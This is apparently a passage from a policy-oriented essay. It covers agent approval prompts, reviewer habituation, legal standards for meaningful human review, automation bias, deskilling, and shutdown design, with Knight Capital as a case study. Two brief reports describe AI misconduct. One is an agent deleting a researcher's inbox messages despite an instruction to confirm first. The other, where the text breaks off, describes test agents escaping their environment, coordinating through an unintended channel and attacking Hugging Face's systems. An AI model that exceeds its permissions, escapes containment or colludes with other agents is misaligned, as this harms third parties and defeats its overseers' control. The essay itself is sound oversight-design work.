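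A second group received approval prompts for only ten actions, which a model had picked out. The ten included all seven actions that went too far, but the group blocked only 53.9% of those seven. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten didn't make people stricter.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group did worst, blocking 97 of 245 actions that went beyond the task, or 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of these actions. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. But it suggests that a user who already knows she never wants something should choose "never", because she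 may well approve it when asked.

### Approval and interruption over time

Reviewers may also become less strict over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who decide whether public software projects should accept code from AI agents. It covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 and divided each reviewer's work into ten consecutive stages. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first stage and 42.4% in the last. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

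The reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general, because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. The agents' submissions weren't getting shorter either. Yu, Jia and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they caution that they didn't measure code quality directly, so the agents may have improved. If the agents did improve, approving more of their code was reasonable. The drop in comments fits either explanation, because better code gives reviewers less to comment on. A project could find out which is right by planting known faults in some submissions and tracking what share of them reviewers catch over time.

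Experienced users of Claude Code approve less by hand but interrupt more. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between one stop and the next.

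Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that the interruptions prevent harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. Interrupting an agent also can't recall an email it has already sent.

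Anthropic concludes that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion fits the available evidence for tasks with dozens of approval prompts.

### Where to put the approval points

The earlier test for whether a decision is worth reviewing still applies, but with an agent, each extra approval prompt may also make the reviewer less likely to catch problems in later ones. A designer should therefore require advance approval only where it achieves something that an automatic block or a later correction can't. Four kinds of action usually meet this condition.

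The agent's plan is the best place to start requiring approval. One approval covers many later actions, and it concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than anyone. It also lets her set limits, such as "don't contact customers". If the agent departs from the plan, it should have to ask again.

Irreversible acts need approval because no later check can undo them, but making the act reversible first is often better. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs and recycle bins, and ask for confirmation when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. For example, an agent that moves files to a recycle bin doesn't need to ask about each one, but it should ask before emptying the bin.

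A new permission deserves more attention than a single action because it authorises everything the agent later does with it. Some requests grant broader permission than they appear to. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a short setup script, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. A permission should cover only what the task requires and expire when the task ends.

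Actions that affect third parties need approval because the user can accept a risk to her own files but not to other people's money or privacy. These actions include sending messages, making payments, publishing and changing shared records. Asking the user doesn't protect third parties if she is careless or doesn't mind harming them, so the agent should be unable to take some of these actions even if she approves.

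Software practitioners make similar distinctions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners were most reluctant to let agents access sensitive data, use privileged access, take destructive actions or do anything outside the intended scope. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may simply be tired. Refusals can be ambiguous too. A user who stops an agent from emailing a file may object to that email or to sharing the file at all, and if the system doesn't ask which, the agent may share the file some other way.

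Approval points fail if the agent asks about an action without showing what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the user's instruction.

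Hossain and colleagues tested 80 volunteers on such requests, along with some whose fault was visible in the action itself. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when the prompt was plain, and 24% when it also showed the original instruction and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one. A plain log of the same facts lowered the rate to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from the added information, and the remaining difference could be chance. An approval point for a message should therefore show at least what the attachment contains and where it came from.

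Some checks are useful even when nothing irreversible is about to happen, because errors build up. If each action is right 98% of the time, ten in a row are all right 82% of the time, but 50 in a row only 36%. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled how to space such checks. A user who finds that something has gone wrong goes back to the last point she confirmed, looks for the first error and has the agent redo everything from there. In simplified form:

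> Expected time per stretch = time to confirm the result + chance of an error × time to find it and redo the work

Suppose, as an invented example, that a task has 60 actions, each right 98% of the time, and that the agent makes no mistakes when it redoes work. Each check takes two minutes, and finding and fixing an error takes half a minute for every action since the last check. Checking and fixing then take about 23 minutes on average with one check at the end, about 16 minutes with four evenly spaced checks, and about two hours with a check after every action. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with 48 people, checks during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Their model minimises time and ignores harm, so it is useful for work that the agent can redo, but not for deciding whether the agent should ask before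 making an irreversible payment.

Something other than the agent also has to enforce the approval points. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, and it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. A separate program should hold the action until the user answers. That program can make mistakes too. When Yan tested software that sorted an agent's tools by their likely consequences, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. For the most harmful actions, withholding the tool or the password from the agent is safer.

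### One task from start to finish

Suppose the benefits agency has learned that its system misreads self-employed people's income. An official asks an AI agent to find the self-employed applicants the agency wrongly refused or underpaid in the past six months, recalculate their awards, pay them what they are owed and write to them. The task involves 240 claims and takes the agent 130 actions.

| Stage | Actions | What the official does |
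|---|---|---|
| Propose a plan | 1 | Changes it, then approves |
| Find and copy the claims | 40 | Nothing |
| Request access to tax records | 1 | Grants narrower access |
| Recalculate the awards | 60 | Checks the first 20 results |
| Update awards and release back pay | 12 | Approves one list of payments |
| Send the letters | 15 | Approves recipients, wording and attachments |
| Delete the working copies | 1 | Approves after checking the records |

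The agent's plan includes recovering money from applicants the system overpaid. The official removes that step because she didn't ask for it and it would take money from people. She adds that the agent may not reduce any award and that each letter may contain only the recipient's own details.

The agent then reads and copies claims without asking for approval. It can't change the originals at this stage, and an automated check still screens its actions. When it requests standing access to the whole tax database, she lets it read only the 240 applicants' records, until the end of the day.

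The agent pauses after the first 20 recalculations. The official checks them and finds that the agent has treated some yearly profits as monthly income. Nobody has received a wrong payment, because the agent is still working on copies. The agent corrects the method before it reaches the other 220 claims, where it would probably have made the same mistake.

Payments need approval because the agency might later have to reclaim the money from people who have spent it on rent. The official sees all the payments in one list, largest first, and opens the largest and a random sample of the rest. She would probably give 240 separate prompts less attention. If any amount or recipient changes after she approves, the agent has to ask again.

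Each letter comes with a calculation sheet, which the agent built from a working file containing everyone's income. The description "Send letter to applicant" would look harmless, but the official needs to see whether a sheet includes other people's data. Software can check all 240 sheets for names that don't belong. Before the agent deletes the working copies, the official makes sure that the agency has kept the records it would need for an appeal.

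The official stops six times, which takes 36 minutes if each stop takes six minutes. Answering 130 separate prompts would take her about 35 minutes, based on the 16 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically spent on a plain prompt. She would then have little chance of noticing the error in the yearly profits. If she had asked only for a list of the people affected, she would have had to approve just the plan and the access to tax records.

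## Making a required human decision effective

Laws often require employers and banks to have a person make a decision, but an employer or bank can satisfy the wording by having someone sign whatever the AI system produces. Ben Wagner named this practice "quasi-automation" in 2019, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). He warned that rules written for fully automated decisions stop applying once a person rubber-stamps the result. Legislators and courts have since tried several ways to determine whether a person actually made the decision.

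### What the laws require

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It permits them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the exception is contract or consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the restriction by adding an employee to the process. Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, the employee's involvement has to be more than a token gesture. She needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data.

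The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The court didn't define "strongly", but its reasoning suggests that any organisation can test its own process by counting how often people with a bad score get a good outcome.

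The Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed the largest penalty of this kind, fining Uber €824,990,000 in a decision dated 17 August 2026 (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and blocked others, some permanently, over low ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint, attributes the fine to a "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026). Uber is appealing and says people are now involved in these decisions (Hennis, 2026, in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*).

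The decision doesn't settle how much human involvement is enough, because nobody took part in the blocks that led to the fine. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to answering that question in April 2023, in a case several drivers brought against Uber. Uber said its staff had reviewed the drivers' dismissals. The court considered the review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications the staff had or that they had spoken to the drivers.

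The EU's AI Act regulates both the design and use of AI systems. Its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits now start on 2 December 2027. Under Article 14, suppliers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Even if both requirements are met, a reviewer could still approve every output.

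One of California's two sets of rules, SB 947, applies to discipline and dismissal from 1 July 2027. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on one, a reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. SmarterArticles notes that the penalty is at most $500 per violation and that workers can't sue.

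From 1 January 2027, the state's privacy regulations cover other important decisions, such as those on loans and housing. Their rules on automated decisions don't apply where there is "human involvement". According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), this means that the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The exemption gives companies a strong reason to claim that they meet this definition.

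Colorado's law, SB 26-189, by contrast, does not exempt companies whose staff review every output (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *Colorado's Updated AI Law*, 2026). It applies to any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision about, for example, a job or a home, and affects the outcome (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). The law does exempt tools that only organise or present information without producing a score, ranking or recommendation that influences the result.

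The rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November 2026 add a presumption that a tool's score or ranking of a person influenced the decision if the employer saw it before or while deciding. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes an example from the rules in which a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies to her, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She can't rebut it if she hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

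The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person who decided had enough time, authority and expertise to analyse substantial information other than the tool's output, and did so. It can also show that it has departed from the tool's output before. If it succeeds, the law's duties on notices and reviews don't apply to the decision, but whether anyone discriminated remains an open question.

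By late November the rules were not yet final. A court order also barred the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on a challenge that the AI company xAI could still bring (Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update*, 2026).

| Rule | What makes the human part real | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A competent person with authority considers all the relevant data | How strongly she may draw on a score |
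| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can understand, disregard and reverse the output | Whether they ever do |
| California, SB 947 | The reviewer corroborates the output with other information | Whether that information can come from the same data |
| California, privacy rules | The reviewer interprets the output, analyses other information and can change the result | How much analysis is enough |
| Colorado, 2026 rules | The employer shows an independent review with enough time, authority and expertise | What to conclude when reviewer and score agree |

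In Britain, the test since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has been whether there is "meaningful human involvement". Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights interpreted this phrase strictly on 14 September 2026, concluding that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" and that reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system (Digital Society & Policy's *Human rights in the loop* (2026)). These conclusions are non-binding advice to the government.

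Colorado's approach is probably the best of these because it makes the employer, who has the records, produce the evidence. Its weak point is the evidence of past disagreement. An employer could overturn a few unimportant outputs just to create such evidence, and an employer with an accurate tool may have little to disagree with. None of the five rules in the table requires anyone to measure whether reviewers catch errors.

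### Five conditions for the reviewer

The laws overlap enough to give a common list of what a reviewer needs: information beyond the AI's output, competence, time, the authority to disagree without being penalised, and a record of what she did. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explains that no single condition is enough because, to intervene, a person needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the control to change it.

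Information helps a reviewer only if it comes from a source the system didn't use. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracked warehouse workers' productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system. A supervisor who checks such a dismissal against the worker's recorded productivity only confirms that the system processed its own figures correctly. She would learn more by asking the worker why the scanner was idle. SB 947 lets employers corroborate an output with personnel records, but many of those records may come from the same monitoring.

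The person making the decision should be competent in both the work and the use of the system. A caseworker, for example, should be able to decide a claim by herself and know where the system tends to fail, such as on self-employed income. Experience makes people less likely to follow the system's errors, but it doesn't fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's rating. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82.3% of the time when that rating was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

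The agency can find out how much time a review takes by timing good caseworkers as they decide claims without the system. Dividing the available staff hours by the number of claims gives only the time staff have for each claim, which may be far less than a review takes.

Formal authority to disagree is easy to grant, but what happens to reviewers who use it matters more. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a two-page form and a supervisor's signature, reviewers will learn to approve. The two should take about the same effort, and any daily claims target should leave time for slow claims. Managers who question reviewers about overrides that went wrong should also question them about approvals that went wrong, since those may have done just as much harm.

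The record should contain the reviewer's own answer, the system's answer, the sources she opened and the reason for her decision. Software should log as much of this as it can, because a reviewer who has to write a paragraph every time will soon start pasting the same one. The organisation needs these details to explain its decisions. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), in an August draft, would require a company to tell people it turned down what part the tool and any human reviewers had played. A company that couldn't explain how the tool had influenced the decision would be breaking the law.

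Even a reviewer who meets all five conditions may miss most errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and found that they often rely on people to do things that, according to the evidence, people can't do reliably. An organisation therefore also has to design the review to keep reviewers attentive, and then test whether the design works.

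### Design measures and the evidence for them

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a caseworker writes down her own answer before she sees the system's, the system's answer can't anchor hers. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two others that make people stop and think, such as a delay before the AI's suggestion appears. Participants choosing ingredients to swap in meals followed wrong suggestions less often under these designs than when the AI gave its answer with an explanation, though they still followed many. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an agency shouldn't choose a design by asking reviewers which they prefer.

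Judging first also produces evidence of how the manager decided. At a hearing on Colorado's rules in October, participants disagreed about what to presume when an independent review and the AI reach the same result (Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026)). Agreement alone can't show whether the manager followed the score or would have chosen the same candidate anyway. A time-stamped answer from before she saw the score is strong evidence of which happened.

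When the caseworker judges first, she does the whole job herself, so the system saves her little time. She may also give too much weight to her own answer. Judging first is therefore most useful for claims where a mistake would be serious and caseworkers are about as accurate as the system.

#### Planting test errors

Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards whether she spotted them. This makes sense because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Two years later, Wolfe and other colleagues found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people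 stay alert when targets became rare again.

Planting errors should also work for claims, though reading a file differs from searching an image. Planted errors let the agency measure catch rates, and they give caseworkers more to find. The agency should tell caseworkers that it plants errors, without saying which claims contain them, and should let each caseworker know soon after her review whether she caught them. It should also vary the errors and copy them from real mistakes that audits have found, because caseworkers will otherwise learn to recognise the planted ones.

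#### Limiting workload and rotating reviewers

EU aviation rules normally require screeners to stop looking at X-ray images after 20 minutes and do something else for at least ten. The evidence for this rule is limited. In *Why Stop After 20 Minutes?* (2020), Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger had professional screeners work for an hour in a simulation, some with breaks and some without. Performance didn't drop over the hour, even without breaks.

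An hour is short compared with a working day, though, and the testers who approved commands for a coding agent did get worse as the number of prompts grew. An agency can set its own limit on shift length by comparing catch rates early and late in a shift. If the rates are the same, shorter shifts won't improve the review.

Rotation gives reviewers a rest, but the stronger reason for it is that they keep doing the work they otherwise only check. A caseworker might spend some days each week interviewing applicants or deciding claims unaided. Rotation can also mean giving one person's approved claims to a colleague who doesn't know about the first decision. If they often disagree, either the rules are unclear or one of them isn't reading the claims.

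#### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether people rely less on automation when they expect to have to justify what they did. Students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong instruction. Those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer wrong instructions than those who expected to justify something else or nothing at all.

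Many offices hold reviewers to account for speed, but this result gives no reason to think that would help. The participants were also students in a laboratory, with no career at risk. In an office, accountability can easily make reviewers more deferential, because people notice a wrong override but usually don't notice a missed error. A fair assessment tests reviewers on cases with known answers and counts both missed errors and wrong changes.

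#### Adding a second reviewer, or a warning

For most systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the AI Act requires two people to confirm each match separately. In another experiment from 2000, *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?*, however, Skitka and colleagues found that two people working together were as likely as one to miss problems and to follow wrong instructions. Separate confirmation is therefore important, because a second person who sees the first one's answer may simply rely on it.

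The same experiment tested training about automation bias, which is close to the awareness that Article 14 calls for. The training reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed problems when the aid gave no warning. So a trained caseworker may be better at questioning a refusal that looks odd, but still overlook a wrong refusal that looks normal.

An agency that can afford only some of these measures should start with planted errors, because they show whether the others are working.

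### Losing the skill to review

Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the machine fails. But an operator who seldom does the work loses the skill for it. When she has to take over, the situation is usually abnormal and requires more skill than normal operation. She may also struggle to notice the problem in time, because even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

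Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this irony to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who hands work to an agent spends less time looking for evidence, doubting it and weighing alternatives. She gradually becomes less familiar with the material she has to review and starts to take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals might reinforce the agent's mistakes in the next model.

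Each step of the argument is plausible, but it comes from a position paper, and most of the paper's evidence is about people who use AI to do their own work. Few studies have followed reviewers long enough to show whether reviewing itself weakens their skill. If it does, a law that requires people to review everything could slowly make them worse at reviewing.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during some examinations. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% during the three months after.

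A fall of six percentage points in three months is alarming if lost skill caused it, but the study was observational and compared different patients before and after. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with the AI, which is also below the earlier rate without it. Because the AI normally improves detection, a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

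Skills don't all fade at the same rate. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. They could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. How well they kept these mental skills seemed to depend partly on whether they followed the flight in their minds while the automation flew. This suggests that reviewing AI decisions needn't erode skill if the reviewer keeps thinking the cases through.

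The equivalent skill for a caseworker is working out an applicant's situation before deciding what the rules provide. Caseworkers who judge a claim before seeing the system's answer practise this on every claim they review. An agency that shows caseworkers the answer from the start should have them decide some claims unaided, perhaps one in ten, and compare their accuracy on those claims each year with their accuracy before the system arrived. New caseworkers need unaided practice most, because they may never acquire the skill if they start by approving the system's answers. They should spend their first months deciding claims unaided.

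### How many reviewers it takes

An agency can test whether it means to have people decide by multiplying the number of cases a day by the minutes each one takes. Suppose the benefits agency sends caseworkers only the 500 claims a week that involve a risk of eviction or a judgment about deliberate homelessness. Allowing ten minutes a claim gave 83 hours a week, or little more than two full-time caseworkers. A review that meets the conditions takes more, as these invented figures show:

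| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a day | 100 real + 4 planted | 104 |
| Minutes a claim | 12 to judge the file + 3 to compare and record + 3 for phone calls | 18 |
| Review time a day | 104 × 18 minutes | 31.2 hours |
| Caseworkers present | 31.2 hours ÷ 5 hours of review each | 6.2 |
| Caseworkers employed | 6.2 ÷ 0.85, to cover leave and sickness | 7.3, so 8 |

The three minutes per claim for phone calls is an average, based on one claim in four needing a 12-minute call. The five-hour limit leaves time for breaks, feedback and other work. Over a year of 225 working days, each of the eight caseworkers would see about 112 planted errors, enough to estimate her catch rate to within about nine percentage points.

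If the agency has money for only three caseworkers, they can spend about seven minutes on each claim, which is too little time to judge the file, so the agency has to send them fewer claims. At 18 minutes per claim, three people can review about 40 real claims a day. The agency should pick the 40 where a mistake would do the most harm and find another form of control for the rest.

Legislators can do the same calculation before they pass a requirement. At this standard, reviewing all 10,000 weekly claims would take about 147 caseworkers. If a bill requires a person to decide every claim but the budget pays for only 20 caseworkers, they will have little choice but to sign most claims unread.

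### Warning signs

Over two months in 2022, doctors at the American insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests that software had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Cigna disputed the account and defended the process as a way to speed up routine payments. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can't have added any judgment about the individual patient.

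Time per case is the easiest sign to check, because most software already records it. The agency should look at the times for individual cases, since a caseworker could average 12 minutes by deciding half her claims in five seconds each and leaving the others open while she does something else. A record of which documents she opened is more informative. If she approved a refusal based on a payslip she never opened, she didn't check the evidence for it, however long the case was open.

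Near-total agreement is harder to interpret, because even a perfect reviewer rarely disagrees with an accurate system. The agency should therefore compare how often each reviewer disagrees with the system to the system's measured error rate. If a system is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who agrees with 99.9% of its outputs catches at most one in 20 of its errors.

The same arithmetic shows when a run without reversals is too long to be luck. Each of the eight caseworkers reviews about 250 real claims in four weeks. With a 2% error rate, about five of those are wrong, and a caseworker with a 60% catch rate should correct about three. If she never changes a correct claim, she will go four weeks without a reversal about one time in 20. Among eight caseworkers, this will happen to someone every few months, so it justifies only a closer look. A run of eight weeks would happen by chance only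 about one time in 400.

These signs can appear even if the caseworker isn't careless. She may have too many claims, have no information beyond what the system used, or have learned that her supervisor dislikes overrides. The agency should check for these causes first, fix what it finds, and then measure her catch rate on planted errors again. If most reviewers still miss most of the errors, the agency should stop calling the decisions human and treat them as automated, with the notices and safeguards the law requires for automated decisions.

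## Monitoring a running system and stopping it

An agency that lets its system decide claims without review can still monitor the results and stop the system when they go wrong. The system keeps issuing wrong decisions until then, so the value of this control depends on how fast people or software act. Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide a stop button or something similar, but a button alone is not enough for a working shutdown.

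### The parts of a shutdown

| What a shutdown needs | In the benefits agency | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A signal | The hourly refusal rate | A fault refuses some people and overpays others, so the rate stays the same |
| A person or rule that reads it | A duty officer, or software that reacts above a set rate | The alert goes to a mailbox nobody opens at night |
| Authority to stop | The duty officer can halt the system without asking | She has to reach a manager who is asleep |
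| A technical means | A switch that stops new decisions | The switch stops one server while copies run on others |
| A safe state | Claims wait, and current awards continue | The halt also freezes rent payments the agency has already approved |
| A fallback service | Caseworkers decide urgent claims | Too few caseworkers still know how |

The duty officer also has less authority in practice if the system has no safe state or fallback service. Her job description may let her halt the system at any time, but she will hesitate if a halt would stop thousands of rent payments. The eight caseworkers who judge the 500 most serious claims each week could continue without the system. The other 9,500 claims would have to wait, and most applicants could probably bear that for a week but not for two months.

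Restarting a system also takes preparation. OpenAI reported that one ordinary outage of its service lasted longer because its engineers had no emergency tool for reconnecting machines that had lost their network connection.

### The loss before a stop

An agency can estimate what a slow shutdown would cost:

> Loss before a stop = decisions an hour × error rate × harm per error × hours to detect the fault and stop the system

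Suppose the benefits agency runs its 10,000 weekly claims as a batch, at 1,000 an hour, and a software update raises the error rate from 2% to 20%. If each error does $5,000 of harm, errors now cost $1 million an hour, a tenth of which would have occurred at the usual error rate. If the batch starts at 10 p.m. and nobody checks it until 6 a.m., the loss is $8 million, and the system has decided four-fifths of the week's claims. If the agency stops the system within fifteen minutes, the loss is at most $250,000.

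At $40 an hour, paying someone to watch the ten-hour batch costs $400. That is worthwhile even if such a fault occurs in only one batch in 10,000, provided she notices it within fifteen minutes. She may miss it because of the limits on attention that Bainbridge described, so software should monitor the batch and alert her when something changes.

The software needs enough decisions to tell a fault from chance. Suppose the system normally refuses 30% of claims, or about 75 in every 250, and the fault raises this to 45%, or about 112. An alarm that goes off above 100 refusals in 250 claims would catch the fault in the first 250 more than nine times in ten, and would almost never go off when there was no fault.

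This alarm does not go off if the fault wrongly refuses some people and wrongly pays as many others. To catch such a fault, caseworkers would have to rework some claims while the system runs. If they rework 20 random claims from each hour and stop the system when they find three errors, they have about a 79% chance of catching the fault in the first hour's sample. At ten minutes a claim, this would occupy about four caseworkers all night.

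Running the system more slowly reduces the loss between the refusal alarm and the stop. If the duty officer takes half an hour to respond, the delay costs $500,000 at 1,000 claims an hour but only $50,000 at 100 an hour. The loss before the alarm stays the same, because it takes about 250 claims to trigger the alarm at any speed. The agency has all week to decide its claims, so it could easily run the system at the slower speed.

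She can use the same figures to work out how sure she should be before she halts the system. Suppose halting it for an hour delays 1,000 claims and each delay does $5 of harm. The halt then costs $5,000, while an hour of the fault costs $1 million. She should halt the system if she thinks there is more than a 0.5% chance that the fault is real, and investigate afterwards.

### Knight Capital and the rules for automated trading

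Trading firms have long relied on this kind of control because their software sends orders too quickly for a person to approve each one. In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how 45 minutes of unwanted trading cost the firm more than $460 million.

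In late July Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old code, so when trading opened on 1 August, the eighth server started running the old code. The old code was supposed to stop sending orders once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had accidentally disabled that check in 2005 and hadn't retested the code. While handling 212 customer orders, the server sent millions of orders to the market.

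Knight could have caught the problem before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old code by name. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and exceeding the limit didn't stop new orders. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the software that sent these orders.

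Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so staff tried to repair it while it kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too.

Stopping the orders didn't undo the damage, because the loss came from positions Knight already held: about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and about $3.15 billion of bets that other shares would fall. If these positions had built up at a steady rate, a halt after five minutes would have left Knight with a ninth of them.

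An SEC rule meant to prevent this had applied to Knight for over a year. It requires brokers to block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if they look mistaken or duplicated. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that it complied. They had mostly listed the controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. When leftover test data cost the firm nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight fixed the system involved but didn't look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

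The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first case under this rule. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, an analysis of the order by the law firm WilmerHale, advised other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

Since January 2018, EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Firms must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself. When a strategy reaches that limit, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee restarts it.

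Under these rules, people set the limits and decide when to restart, but nobody has to react within seconds. The benefits agency could likewise have its system stop itself whenever more than 100 of 250 claims end in refusal. But the agency has less incentive to do so than a trading firm, because most of the harm from wrong refusals falls on applicants. Knight neglected its controls even though it bore the $460 million loss itself.

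### How long it took to stop AI agents in 2026

Choosing a signal to monitor is harder for an AI agent, because no single count covers the many kinds of things it does. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI hadn't intended, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

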